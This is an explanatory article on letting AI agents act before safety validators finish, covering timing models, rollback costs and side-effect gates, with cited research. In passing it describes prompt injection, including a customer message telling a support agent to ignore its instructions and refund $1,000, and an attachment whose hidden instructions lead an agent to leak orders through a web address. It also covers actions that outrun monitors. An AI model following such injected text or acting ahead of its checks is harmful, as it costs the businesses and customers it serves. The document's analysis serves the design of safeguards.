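# Letting AI agents act before a safety check finishes: time saved and harm that cannot be undone

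## What it means to act before the check is finished

Optimistic execution means letting an AI agent start each action while a safety check of that action is still running. If the action passes, the check has not delayed the agent. If it fails, the surrounding software has to stop the action, reverse it or otherwise make up for it. A blocking check is more cautious because it must finish before the action can start. Developers use both, sometimes in the same product. The choice depends on how long the agent would have to wait for the check and how much damage an unchecked action could do in that time.

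### An agent, its tools and its validator

An agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model requests a tool, a program runs, and the result goes back into the text the model works from. Each request is a tool call, and the model keeps making them until it has finished the task. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, also defines an agent by its tools, which let it run code, call outside services or send messages.

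A customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, drafts a reply, refunds $40 and emails the customer. The lookup only reads data, and the draft exists only in the agent's working memory. The refund and the email each have a side effect, meaning a change outside that memory. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product teams, similarly distinguishes data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which update records or send messages.

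A validator is anything that judges an action, and its decision to accept or reject the action is the verdict. For the refund, the validator might be a rule (no refund above $50), a classifier (a model that sorts requests into safe and unsafe), a second language model that reads the whole conversation, or a human supervisor. Researchers and vendors also call validators verifiers, guardrails or monitors. A validator might reject a refund for an ordinary reason, such as a colleague having already paid the customer back, or because someone is trying to manipulate the agent. OpenAI gives the example of a customer message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000.

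### One refund, four arrangements

Suppose the payment and mail programs each take one second, the agent takes two seconds to write the email, and the validator takes five seconds for each check. The validator checks only the refund and the email. The clock starts when the agent issues the refund call.

| Arrangement | Refund and email both done | A rejection of the refund arrives | What the customer has by then |
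|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking check | second 14 | second 5 | nothing |
| Optimistic execution with a parallel check | second 4 | second 5 | $40 and an email |
| Holding the effect until the verdict | second 8 | second 5 | nothing |
| Review after the task | second 4 | that evening | $40, an email and an afternoon to act on both |

With a blocking check, each action waits for its own verdict, so the delays add up. The refund waits until second 5 and goes through by second 6. The agent finishes writing the email by second 8, but the email waits for its verdict until second 13 and is sent at second 14. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of developer documentation, describes nearly the same case. When a support agent calls a tool that cancels an order, the software records a request for approval instead of executing the tool. The run resumes from the same point once somebody approves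 or rejects the request. A program can also do the blocking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that judges the tool calls of the company's programming agent before they run.

With optimistic execution, the refund and its check start together. The money has moved by second 1 and the email is out by second 4, but the verdict on the refund arrives only at second 5. OpenAI uses the term "optimistic execution" for the default behaviour of its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The main agent produces its output while the guardrails run alongside, and a violation raises an error. These guardrails may check the customer's message rather than the refund itself, but the agent can still act before the check finishes. OpenAI advises developers to block when starting the agent would cost or risk too much, and to check in parallel when speed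 matters more than avoiding "speculative work". That phrase understates the possible harm. A late rejection wastes some computation if the agent has only been writing text, but in the refund example the shop has already lost $40.

Holding is a middle course in which the agent keeps working while its actions wait in a queue to be checked. The refund request enters the queue, and the agent receives a provisional answer that the refund is on its way. The agent then writes the email, which also enters the queue. At second 5 the verdict on the refund arrives and the software commits the refund, making it real and visible to others. The email's verdict arrives at second 7, and the email is sent by second 8. A rejection empties the queue, and the customer never learns that anything was in it. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, built a monitor of this kind for programming agents. Holding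 works only if the agent can continue without the payment program's real answer.

Review after the task means letting every action run and then judging the finished result. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, call this "post-facto validation" and argue that people often find it much easier to judge an outcome than to judge a proposed action or a piece of code beforehand. They pair it with an undo function and, for actions that cannot be undone, damage confinement, which limits what the agent can touch. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but still keep the agent away from the bank account. A low spending cap on the support agent would serve the same purpose.

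The arrangements differ most in their exposure window, which is the time from the start of an action until a rejection has stopped both the action and what follows from it. Suppose that under optimistic execution the refund's rejection arrives at second 5, when the agent has already moved on to closing the customer's ticket. If the order to halt takes another second to get through, the exposure window is six seconds. A blocking check leaves no window because the rejected refund never starts, and holding leaves none because the refund never leaves the queue. Under evening review the window lasts for hours, and the action and its effects may be complete before a rejection can stop them.

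The definition says "actually" because software can report a stop that has not happened. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tests agent frameworks for this failure. In one probe, a user cancels a run while a tool is still working in the background. The framework fails if it reports the cancellation and the tool still takes effect afterwards. Another probe uses a timeout instead of a cancellation.

Repair is a separate job and comes later still. It can be a rollback, which restores the state from before the action, or compensation, a new action that offsets one that nobody can erase. The shop may be able to cancel the refund, but it can only send a correction for the email.

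*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, groups checks by when they run into pre-execution, runtime and post-hoc. These categories are coarser than those in the table above. A parallel check and a held effect would presumably both count as runtime, but when the check rejects the action, the customer already has the $40 under a parallel check and has nothing under a held effect.

### Betting on the choice and betting on the verdict

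Computer scientists use the word "speculation" for work that starts before anyone knows whether its result will be used. In agent research, the word has two meanings.

One is a bet on what the agent will choose. While the main model is still working out its next step, a smaller, faster model guesses that step and the software runs it. When the complaint about the lamp arrives, for example, the small model guesses that an order lookup is next, and the result is ready by the time the main model requests it. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) speeds up agents this way. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) distinguishes between guesses at the next tool call, guesses at a tool's answer, and chains of both. A correct guess at the next call saves either the tool's running time or the fast model's lead over the main model, whichever is shorter.

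Optimistic execution means acting on a bet that the safety check will pass. For example, an agent has decided to issue a refund and chosen the amount, but it acts before the validator has accepted or rejected them. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) distinguishes this bet on the verdict from a bet on the input. Its own method starts a step on a guessed input before the real one exists, whereas *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) starts the step on the real input while verification runs in the background.

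A wrong guess about the agent's next step produces an unneeded lookup, which the software discards, but a wrong guess that the safety check will approve an action means the agent has already done something it should not have done. Side effects are a problem for both kinds of guess. Ye and colleagues assume that discarded calls leave no visible trace outside the system, or that the system can roll them back. Fareed rules out speculation on any step that immediately sends an email or charges a card, since running the step again with the right input does not unsend the message.

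### The database idea behind it

The plan of working first and validating afterwards comes from database research. When many programs read and change the same records at once, they can cause errors. For example, two programs might both read that one lamp is left in stock, and both sell it. The usual remedy is locking, in which a program reserves the records it needs and the others wait. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, objected that locking may be necessary only in the worst case. In their simplest example, two programs run transactions (bundles of reads and writes that belong together) at the same rate, and each transaction touches one of *n* records at random. A lock is then necessary only about once in every *n* transactions, and the other locks are overhead.

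Their alternative splits a transaction into three phases:

1. In the read phase, the program reads whatever it needs without locks and makes all its changes on private copies.
2. In the validation phase, the system looks at the transactions that finished in the meantime. In the basic version, if any of them wrote to a record that this transaction had read, the transaction may rest on stale data, and validation fails.
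3. In the write phase, which only a validated transaction reaches, the private copies replace the originals and everyone can see the changes.

A transaction that fails validation discards its copies and starts again. Locking slows every transaction a little, while the optimistic method makes the few that collide repeat their work, so it adds less work overall when collisions are rare. Kung and Robinson calculated that in a large tree-shaped index with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, one insertion would have a less than 0.07% chance of invalidating another running at the same time. They saw an advantage for the method in systems where conflict is "highly unlikely". Because an unlucky transaction can fail repeatedly, they proposed locking the entire database until that transaction got through.

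The agents in *VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) search for signals that predict stock returns. The paper presents its scheme of speculating, validating and then committing or aborting as part of this tradition.

But agents that act before the check finishes follow the 1981 database design only in part. In that design, nobody outside a transaction sees its changes until validation has succeeded. Kung and Robinson treated even returning the answer to a query as a write that has to pass validation, which is sensible because whoever receives the answer can act on it. An agent breaks this rule when it sends an email before the check finishes. The database precedent therefore supports holding the refund and the email until the verdict, and gives much less support to sending them at once.

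Database validation can establish that a transaction is safe to commit by comparing lists of records. But deciding whether a customer deserves $40 requires judgment, so a validator can wrongly approve or reject the payment.

### Four premises

The case for letting an agent's actions run ahead of their checks rests on four premises.

1. **Most actions are acceptable.** If the validator rejected every third refund, the shop would lose in repairs what it gained in speed. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. The company also suspects that many of them click through by reflex, so the figure is weaker evidence about the actions than it looks.

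2. **Checking takes noticeable time.** A rule that compares $40 with a limit finishes before anyone could notice, and there is nothing to gain by running ahead of it. A second language model that reads the whole conversation may need several seconds, and a supervisor may be at lunch.

3. **Rejected actions can be reversed.** The reversal may be a true rollback or only a compensation that leaves the customer and the shop about where they should have been. Of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents, just 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model did the classifying, one call at a time, with little view of the systems around each call. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is the last thing the support agent does.

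4. **The verdict arrives before reversal becomes costly.** An action can be reversible in principle and still fail this test. The shop might cancel a refund easily while the payment is pending, and with much more trouble after the customer has spent the money. Patil and colleagues make the same observation about email, which nobody can unsend once some time has passed. What counts is whether the validator's five seconds, or the supervisor's lunch hour, fit inside that time.

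## How much time parallel checking saves

The refund task had only two checks, but a longer task has many, and an agent under blocking checks waits for each one. The time saved by running checks in parallel depends mainly on how long a check takes compared with the work around it.

### The arithmetic of overlap

A step is the work an agent does to produce one thing that needs checking, typically running a tool, reading the result and choosing its next action. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step takes *e* seconds and each check takes *v* seconds.

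If a task has *n* steps that each take *e* seconds to run and *v* seconds to check, it takes *n*(*e* + *v*) seconds with blocking checks, because the agent waits for each check before continuing. With full overlap, the agent starts each step while the validator is still checking the previous one, so the steps run back to back in *ne* seconds. Only the last check adds time, because no later step runs alongside it. The total is therefore *ne* + *v* seconds, which saves (*n* − 1)*v* seconds.

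A task of ten 3-second steps, each followed by a 2-second check, takes 50 seconds if the agent waits for every check and 32 seconds if each check overlaps with the next step, a saving of 36%. As tasks get longer, the saving approaches the share of its time that a waiting agent spends on checks, which is *v*/(*e* + *v*) for steps of length *e* and checks of length *v*. In this example the limit is 40%.

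Real agents can have similar timings. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard model that determines whether an agent should execute an action, ask the user or refuse. Over 277 tool-use steps, an agent running on GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step and the guard took 1.57 seconds, so running the two in parallel could save at most about 30% of the time on a long task. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds, so running it in parallel could save at most 4%.

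The formula assumes that the validator can run several checks at once, which a human supervisor usually can't. If checks run one at a time and take longer than steps, a queue builds up and the total time becomes *e* + *nv*. For ten 2-second steps with 5-second checks, blocking takes 70 seconds, overlap with simultaneous checks takes 25, and overlap with a single queue takes 52. In the queued case, the last verdict arrives 32 seconds after the agent has finished the last step.

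### What a rejection costs

Suppose the validator takes two seconds to reject step four. A blocked agent waits for the result, then starts step four again. An overlapped agent works on step five during those two seconds, then has to discard that work. The discarded work took *v* seconds, but the blocked agent would have spent that time waiting, so the only extra delay is the rollback time, *b*.

An overlapped step therefore saves *v* seconds if the validator accepts it and costs *b* seconds if the validator rejects it. If *r* is the rejection rate, the average saving per overlapped step is

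(1 − *r*)*v* − *rb*

With a 5% rejection rate and a 4-second rollback, each step that overlaps with a check saves an average of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.7 seconds. Nine of the ten steps overlap with a check, which saves 15.3 seconds in total, so the task takes about 34.7 seconds instead of the 50 it takes under blocking. Both totals exclude the time spent redoing rejected steps, which is the same either way.

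Parallel checking stops saving time when the rejection rate *r* reaches *v*/(*v* + *b*), which here is one in three. At a 5% rejection rate, blocking would be faster only if each rollback took more than 38 seconds. Judged on time alone, parallel checking is usually the better choice when checks take a second or more.

But the model assumes that a rollback always works and always takes the same time, which favors overlap. If checks take longer than steps, the agent may be several actions ahead when a rejection arrives, and the software then has more to reverse. The discarded work also uses up paid model calls, so an operator has to decide how much a saved second is worth. Fareed builds that figure into the decision to run ahead.

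### A measured case: validators slower than the work

Ro and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in Sherlock, a system that continues with a task while validators check its earlier outputs. A language model first divides the task into a graph of subtasks, and further model calls carry them out, sometimes with tools. The validators can revise an output as well as accept or reject it. In one method a model criticises and revises its own answer, in another the system samples several answers and takes the majority, and in a third two models debate. An output counts as rejected if the revision differs too much from it.

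Applying one such validator to one output increased latency by a factor of up to 28.9 and cost by a factor of up to 53.2, compared with running unchecked. So Sherlock first decides which subtasks to check. Ro and colleagues injected faults into more than 100 workflows and found that errors in the final subtask did the most damage, followed by errors in the first. Later subtasks often corrected mistakes made in the middle. Sherlock therefore gives priority to the last subtask, then the first, then those that combine the most inputs, until the budget runs out. A small trained model chooses the validator for each. On average, accuracy was 18.3% higher than without checks.

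Letting an agent act before a check finishes is worthwhile only if the check leaves most outputs unchanged. Ro and colleagues define the match rate as the share of outputs that validators leave unchanged. It was commonly above 0.6 to 0.8 for instruction-following, coding and mathematics, but it varied much more on tool-use tasks and fell to between 0.10 and 0.13 with some validators. These low rates are a problem for applying the method to agents, whose work consists largely of tool calls.

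Sherlock also limits how far work can run ahead by starting later subtasks only if their combined running time is shorter than the validator's. During a 5-second check, two successive 2-second subtasks may run, but a third has to wait. When subtasks run in parallel, only the slowest at each stage counts toward the total. The rule suits validators that are slower than the work they check. Taken literally, it would allow no overlap in the ten-step example, because a 3-second step does not fit inside a 2-second check.

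Within that limit, the operator can set a budget for wasted computation. If *m* is the match rate, then

expected waste = (1 − *m*) × (cost of running and checking every subtask that ran ahead)

Suppose two subtasks run ahead, and each costs 1 cent to run and 3 cents to check, so 8 cents is at stake. The expected waste is 2.4 cents with a match rate of 0.7 and 7.2 cents with a match rate of 0.1.

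When a validator revises an output, Sherlock checks how much the text changed, so that a trivial edit such as a changed comma doesn't undo the steps that followed. It compares the two versions using ROUGE-L, a score for how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. This takes less than 0.05 seconds, while asking another language model would take 2 to 3 seconds. If the score is above a threshold, Sherlock keeps the work done before the validator finished.

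Ro and colleagues tested ROUGE-L against a language model's judgments of whether two answers were equivalent. Their measure, AUC, is 1 for a score that always ranks equivalent pairs above different ones and 0.5 for random ranking. ROUGE-L's AUC was 0.83 on instruction-following and 0.88 on tool use, but only 0.56 on code and 0.35 on mathematics. The mathematics result is worse than chance, perhaps because two solutions can share nearly all their wording and end in different numbers. None of the other quick measures was reliable for code or mathematics either, so Sherlock always rolls back in full on those tasks.

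Ro and colleagues report the time saved on two measures. Time to finish execution runs until the last subtask produces its output, which a validator may still reject. Time to finish verification runs until the final checked answer is available. The table gives the average reduction in each, compared with the same system when it waits for its validators.

| Benchmark | Main kind of task | Reduction in time to finish execution | Reduction in time to finish verification |
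|---|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection | following instructions | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA | mathematics | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 62.9% | 48.7% |

Sherlock reports cutting "execution time" by up to 48.7%, but this figure is the reduction in time to finish verification on LiveCodeBench, which had the largest saving of the three benchmarks. Verification time is the right measure for a safety check because the answer may still change until verification finishes. The saving on the other two benchmarks was between a fifth and a third. These are average savings, and at the 99th percentile on OMEGA, which only one run in a hundred exceeds, overlap reduced verification time by just 5.5%.

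These results come from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and match rates could be quite different for a stronger one. A bigger limitation is that Sherlock's rollback only discards generated text and reruns the affected subtasks with the corrected input. It does not have to recover a payment or recall an email. The measurements are therefore good evidence about overlapping checks with reading, reasoning and drafting, but almost no evidence about how long it takes to reverse a real side effect.

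### Speedups from guessing the next action

More measurements exist for the other approach, in which a system guesses what the agent will do next. Three of these systems show the practical downsides of starting work early, although they reduce a different kind of waiting than parallel checking does.

Ye and colleagues tested the idea on chess between two language models. While one player thought, a quicker configuration of the same model guessed its move, and the other player began working on replies. With three guesses per move, one of them was right 54.7% of the time, and games took 19.5% less time. In a simulated shop, the guessing models correctly predicted between 22% and 38% of the agent's calls before the customer had finished typing. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, three guesses included the right call up to 46% of the time. The shop and Wikipedia figures are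 accuracy rates, so they don't directly measure the time saved.

For long tasks, their formula for the share of time saved is

*p*/(1 + *p*) × *a*/(*a* + *g*)

where *p* is the chance that a guess is right, *a* is the average time of the real call and *g* is the average time of the guess. Even perfect, instant guesses save only 50%. The basic method looks one step ahead and makes no new guess while it is using a correct one, so at best it runs the steps in pairs. At the accuracy seen in chess, an instant guess would save 35%. The measured 19.5% is lower partly because guessing takes time.

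*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies guessing to programming agents, which can spend minutes waiting for tests and builds. A small model predicts the next tool call, and the software runs it in a private copy of the workspace. If the main agent then requests the same call and the files that the call read have not changed, the result is ready. The system ran 1.31 times as fast as an ordinary agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks. On 18 very long tasks it was 1.27 times as fast, measured by the time needed to reach the same number of completed tool calls because some runs hit a six-hour limit.

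Tasks that spent a larger share of their time in tools sped up more. If that share is *f*, overlapping all of that time with other work can make a task at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. One task spent 3.6% of its time in tools, so it could run at most 1.04 times as fast. Another spent 74% of its time in tools and could run at most 3.84 times as fast; it ran 2.07 times as fast.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, hid the main model's thinking time instead. They trained a very small model on the main model's past actions. It proposes two or three actions in a row, and the main model then works out its own choice at each of those points simultaneously. The system keeps the proposals up to the first mismatch and substitutes the main model's choice there. When tools are fast, the speedup is roughly

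*c*/(*β* + *D*)

Here *c* is the number of actions completed per round, *β* is the wait for the main model and *D* is the time spent proposing, both measured in ordinary model steps. A more accurate guesser can therefore make the agent slower if it takes longer to propose actions. When Xu and colleagues had the main model make the proposals with its reasoning switched off, they matched at least about as often as the trained small model's. But each proposal took 3.3 to 4 times as long, and the speedup on two planning benchmarks was only 1.16 and 1.13, compared with roughly 1.4 to 1.5 for the small model.

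| Source | Waiting that a correct guess hides | How often the guess was right | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, chess | the other player's thinking | 54.7% | 19.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | tools running | 42% | about 21–26% |
| Xu and colleagues, smallest guesser | the main model's thinking | 64–75% | about 9–39% |

These speedups do not apply to parallel checking. A system that acts before the verdict already has the agent's real action, so it spends no time proposing actions. It also only has to predict that the validator will accept the action, which is easier than picking one action out of many. If the validator accepts the great majority of actions, this prediction will be right far more often than any in the table.

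Parallel checking can save at most the time an agent would otherwise spend waiting for safety verdicts, just as Yu and colleagues' approach can save at most the time their agents spend running tools.

Being able to undo actions also takes time. Yu and colleagues found that discarding a wrong guess took between 0.5 and 5 seconds, regardless of how many later guesses depended on it, so the 4-second rollback in the worked example is realistic for files in an isolated workspace. They also spent time on each guess before knowing whether it was right. Copying the workspace, recording what the tool touched, checking it and committing the result typically added 1 to 3 seconds per guess, or 8 to 12 seconds when the tool needed its own copy of the data.

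A parallel checker may not need all of that machinery, but it needs some of it to roll anything back. In the worked example, each overlapped step saved 1.7 seconds. One second of preparation per step would reduce the saving to 0.7 seconds, and three seconds would turn it into a loss of 1.3 seconds.

Running ahead also uses more hardware. Yu and colleagues' guessing models needed about 0.9 times as much GPU time as the main agent, enough to serve almost one more user at ordinary speed.

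### When the gain vanishes

Parallel checking saves little time when the check is already fast. The rule checks in *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on a personal computer, took 0.198 milliseconds on average. Hempel and colleagues' monitor takes about two milliseconds to intercept an operation.

A slow validator can also add little delay if the system rarely calls it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) puts quick, fixed checks in front of a language-model judge that takes 1.2 seconds per call. Judging every action would add 2.4 seconds to an average task. The quick checks settle all but 3.1% of decisions, which cuts the average added delay to 0.073 seconds per task. No action has to run before its check finishes.

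Replacing the slow validator with a faster one can also save time, but the agent may complete fewer tasks. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a fast permission check with a language-model judge on the same simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Reviewing an ordinary task took an average of 1.33 seconds with the fast check and 4.80 seconds with the judge. On tasks that the agent completed under both, the fast check reduced total time from 10.60 to 7.60 seconds. Both guards stopped every attack from reaching its goal, but the agent completed only 80% of ordinary tasks with the fast check, compared with 89% with the judge.

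Slow tools also shrink the gain, because they make *e* large and the waiting that overlap can remove becomes a small part of the task. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) takes about 0.6 seconds per check and makes about four checks per task. The total is 2.5 seconds, or 7.24% of the task time, so even perfect overlap could not save more than that. For programming agents, the share can be even smaller. *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces written rules on what an agent may do, cites averages of 4 to 6 seconds for a single shell command and several minutes for a task. Its own checking takes 4.38 seconds for the whole run, so hiding all of it would save less than 3% of a three-minute task.

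Slow tools can help or hurt a system that guesses actions, depending on which delays it hides. Yu and colleagues' method works because tools are slow. Xu and colleagues' method still has to run the tools while it makes proposals. When they added 5 seconds to every tool call, the speedup fell from 1.58x to 1.20x on a customer-support benchmark and from 1.20x to 1.02x, almost no speedup, on a second benchmark.

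Running ahead can be slower than waiting if too many guesses are wrong. Before Xu and colleagues trained their small model, its poor guesses slowed the agent to 0.94 times its normal speed on one benchmark. Yu and colleagues estimate that their system breaks even when about 20% of its guesses are right. For parallel checking, the break-even point depends on how long it takes to prepare for a rollback and to carry one out. If checks take 2 seconds and rollbacks take 4, parallel checking loses time once the validator rejects more than a third of steps. If each step also needs a second of preparation, the break-even point falls to one in six.

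Some of the validators in Sherlock would far exceed either limit on tool-use tasks. With a match rate of 0.10, and if every revision forced a rollback, the ten-step task would take about 81 seconds under overlap and 50 under blocking. Many of those revisions may have been harmless rewording, so the result depends heavily on the similarity test. Rejecting a good action causes the same delay as catching a bad one, so false alarms count in full towards *r*.

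## Which actions are low-risk enough to run unchecked

"Low-risk" can mean that an action is unlikely to be wrong, that a mistake would do little harm, or that a mistake could be reversed. Some of the support agent's tool calls have one of these properties without the others.

| Action | Unlikely to be wrong? | Cheap if wrong? | Reversible if wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order the agent may not need | No | Yes | Nothing to reverse |
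| Emailing the customer that a refund is on its way | Yes | Usually | No |
| Deleting an account at the customer's request | Yes | No | Not without a backup |
| Suspending an account on a suspicion of fraud | No | No | Yes |

How often an action is wrong determines whether running ahead saves time. The other two properties determine how much damage remains after a rejection. A high acceptance rate can therefore be misleading. If a validator accepts 97% of an agent's actions and most of those are lookups, the rate is a poor guide to how often the agent deletes the wrong account.

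Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that reversibility is not a single scale either. Two programs can each add 1 to a counter in either order, but running the same addition twice gives the wrong total. Deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but the result can depend on whether the deletion comes before or after another program's update.

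### The admissibility test

Fareed proposes a test for starting an action early that ignores how likely the action is to be wrong. The action must meet at least one of three conditions:

1. **It has no side effect.** The agent can look up an order early because the software can simply discard an unneeded result.
2. **A corrected run replaces it without duplication.** Suppose the agent writes a delivery address into a customer's record under a fixed ID. If the address was wrong, the corrected run overwrites it and leaves one record with the right address.
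3. **The software holds its effect behind a commit.** An email can wait in an outgoing queue until its verdict arrives.

An action that meets none of these conditions has to wait, no matter how much time an early start would save. Fareed's expected-value rule applies only to actions that already meet at least one condition, because the only loss from failure it includes is wasted computation. An ordinary refund meets none of them, because it moves money immediately and a second refund would pay the customer again.

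Fareed wrote the test for steps that start on a guessed input, and its second condition is weaker when the guess is about a safety verdict. After a wrong guess about the input, the step runs again with the right input and overwrites the mistake. But if a validator rejects a change of address because the request came from an impostor, there is no corrected run, so the impostor's address stays in the record until something restores the old one.

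An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, but it can still be unsafe. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file. Deleting it twice leaves the same state as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss. Song, Zhao and colleagues instead ask whether an early call could cause an unrecoverable effect visible outside the system. Their standard is looser than Fareed's in one respect, since it also permits early actions that a later action can compensate for.

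### What a side-effect gate prevents and what it costs

SPECMEM speeds up an agent by retrieving a similar call from the user's history and offering it as a draft of the next call, which the main model then verifies. The draft is a guess about what the agent will choose, not about whether a safety check will pass, but running it before verification finishes carries the same danger.

Song and colleagues simulated that danger with 14 tools that had irreversible effects, such as transferring money or deleting a database table, and 7 safe tools. Each stream contained 400 calls, 45% of them to the irreversible tools. The draft always repeated the user's previous call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user wanted a different target. The researchers gave each irreversible tool a severity from 1 to 10 and compared three policies. The table gives averages per stream.

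| Policy | Wrong irreversible actions | Total severity | Early runs without irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every draft early | 124 | 800 | 255 |
| Run irreversible drafts early only if confidence is above 0.7 | 40 | 255 | 244 |
| Never run irreversible drafts early | 0 | 0 | 214 |

"Confidence" here means how closely the new request resembled the stored one. Requiring high confidence reduced the harm by about two thirds, but some of the remaining mistakes were of the maximum severity. A request to pay one supplier can look almost identical to a request to pay another. When Song and colleagues replayed calls from a public benchmark, they found wrong drafts with a similarity as high as 0.9995. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would still have run between 33% and 60% of the wrong drafts.

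The zero in the last row follows from the policy's definition, so the delays are more informative. The gate delayed about 41 correct actions per stream and prevented 124 wrong ones. That is a good trade, but about three quarters of the irreversible drafts in this simulation were wrong. If only 3% had been wrong, the same gate would have prevented about 5 wrong actions and delayed about 160 correct ones. Whether that would still be worthwhile depends on how much harm those 5 actions would have caused.

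### Running reads and stopping at the first change

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, built a similar gate into a working agent called SpecAgent. A small model carries out most of the task, running searches and lookups immediately but stopping at the first action that would change something, such as modifying an order. A much larger model then reviews the recent steps and the waiting action, keeps everything before the first bad step, and replaces that step. If six steps in a row (eight on one benchmark) only read data, the software accepts them without review.

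| Benchmark | Small model alone | SpecAgent | Large model alone | Time per task, SpecAgent | Time per task, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 126 s | 305 s |
| Retail customer service | 80.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 88 s | 162 s |
| Business workflows | 6.8% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 175 s | 307 s |
| Food delivery | 34.0% | 44.5% | 48.0% | 135 s | 197 s |

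The percentages are shares of tasks completed. The time savings come mainly from letting a small, fast model write most of the steps, so they do not measure the benefit of parallel checking. In a separate test where the small model was no faster than the large one, SpecAgent saved almost no time or took longer.

Wang and colleagues provided a better test of the read–write split when they changed it on the retail tasks. In one version they also reviewed the reads, and in another they held the agent's replies to customers. Each change more than tripled the number of calls to the large model and made the agent take 2.5 to 3 times as long, and the agent completed fewer tasks.

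Wang and colleagues also ran the code that Ye and colleagues released for Speculative Actions. It executed guessed calls in the live environment without filtering out calls that would change it. The agent completed 72.0% of airline tasks and only 48.5% of retail tasks, less than the small model alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unfiltered calls were partly responsible but did not investigate. The design in Ye and colleagues' paper includes safeguards that the released code lacked.

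In SpecAgent's customer-service and food-delivery tests, the agent sends its replies without waiting, because a reply doesn't change the database. This classification is debatable, since a customer who reads that a refund has been approved may hold the shop to it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that replies cannot be undone, and they hold back the final message on benchmarks where it is the graded answer.

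A strict split also delays some of the slow actions that would benefit most from an early start. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *AOSPEC* that the 17% of programming agents' tool calls lasting at least a second took up 97% of all tool time. Their system runs some of these calls early in an isolated copy of the environment, so it can discard the changes if the guess was wrong. This extends Fareed's third condition to file changes, but not to emails or payments, which a copied file system cannot contain.

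### Hard cases for the read–write split

A web request can send private data in its address, even when the agent is only reading a page. Suppose the support agent opens a courier's tracking page at an address that contains the customer's name and order number. The courier receives both as soon as the request arrives, and they cannot be taken back if the safety check later rejects the request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request.

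*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve policies for limiting such leaks when an agent sends calls it guesses it will need. Restricting early calls to read-only tools did not reduce what an outside service could infer about the user's intentions, and neither did lists of permitted tools or filters applied afterwards. The only policies that worked were those that changed or suppressed a call before it went out. OpenAI takes this approach by checking outgoing requests for information from the conversation. If the check finds any, the software asks the user to confirm or blocks the request, so some reads have to wait.

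Reads can also bring hostile instructions into the agent's context. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from text an attacker has placed in a web page or email. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, warn that the danger depends on which tools an agent has in the same session. An attacker can steal data if the agent reads untrusted content and can both access private information and send information out.

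An agent can leak data without taking any action that counts as a change. The support agent might open a customer's attachment that contains hidden instructions, follow them to look up other customers' orders, and then request a web address with those orders written into it. A strict read–write split would treat all three steps as reads and let them run without waiting for a check. One remedy is to tighten the rules for the rest of the session once the agent has read untrusted content. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode instead limits outgoing requests. In a description quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that hostile instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers.

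Fareed includes drafts among his examples of held effects, but a draft is held only if nobody can act on it. If the agent saves "refund approved" as a draft in a shared ticket, a colleague may see it and phone the customer. Deleting the draft after a rejection does not undo the call. Trofimov and Novikov describe a similar case in which one branch of an agent's work reserves a room, another sends invitations naming it, and the first branch then cancels the reservation. They therefore treat who can see an effect before it is final as a separate question from whether it can be reversed. A draft that only the agent can see would avoid the problem.

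The risk of deleting a file depends on where it is stored. Deletion is reversible if the disk has recent backups, but otherwise it is permanent. A single risk label for the delete tool will therefore be wrong in one of these cases unless the software also checks where the file is stored. Song and colleagues make a similar point about payments that are safe to repeat only if the request includes an identifier that prevents duplicates, and suggest judging such calls individually.

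### Small actions that add up

Actions that are acceptable individually can be harmful together. Suppose the shop lets its agent issue any refund of up to $50 without waiting, and somebody tricks the agent into issuing twenty refunds of $40. Each refund is within the limit, but the shop loses $800. A validator that checks one refund at a time may never detect the problem. Even a validator that would reject the first refund could be too late to prevent much of the loss. If each refund takes one second and each check takes five, the agent has paid out $200 by the time the first check finishes.

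Trofimov and Novikov give an example that involves no attacker. An agent with a €1,500 travel budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel, and the traveler is left with a nonrefundable flight for a trip that is no longer happening.

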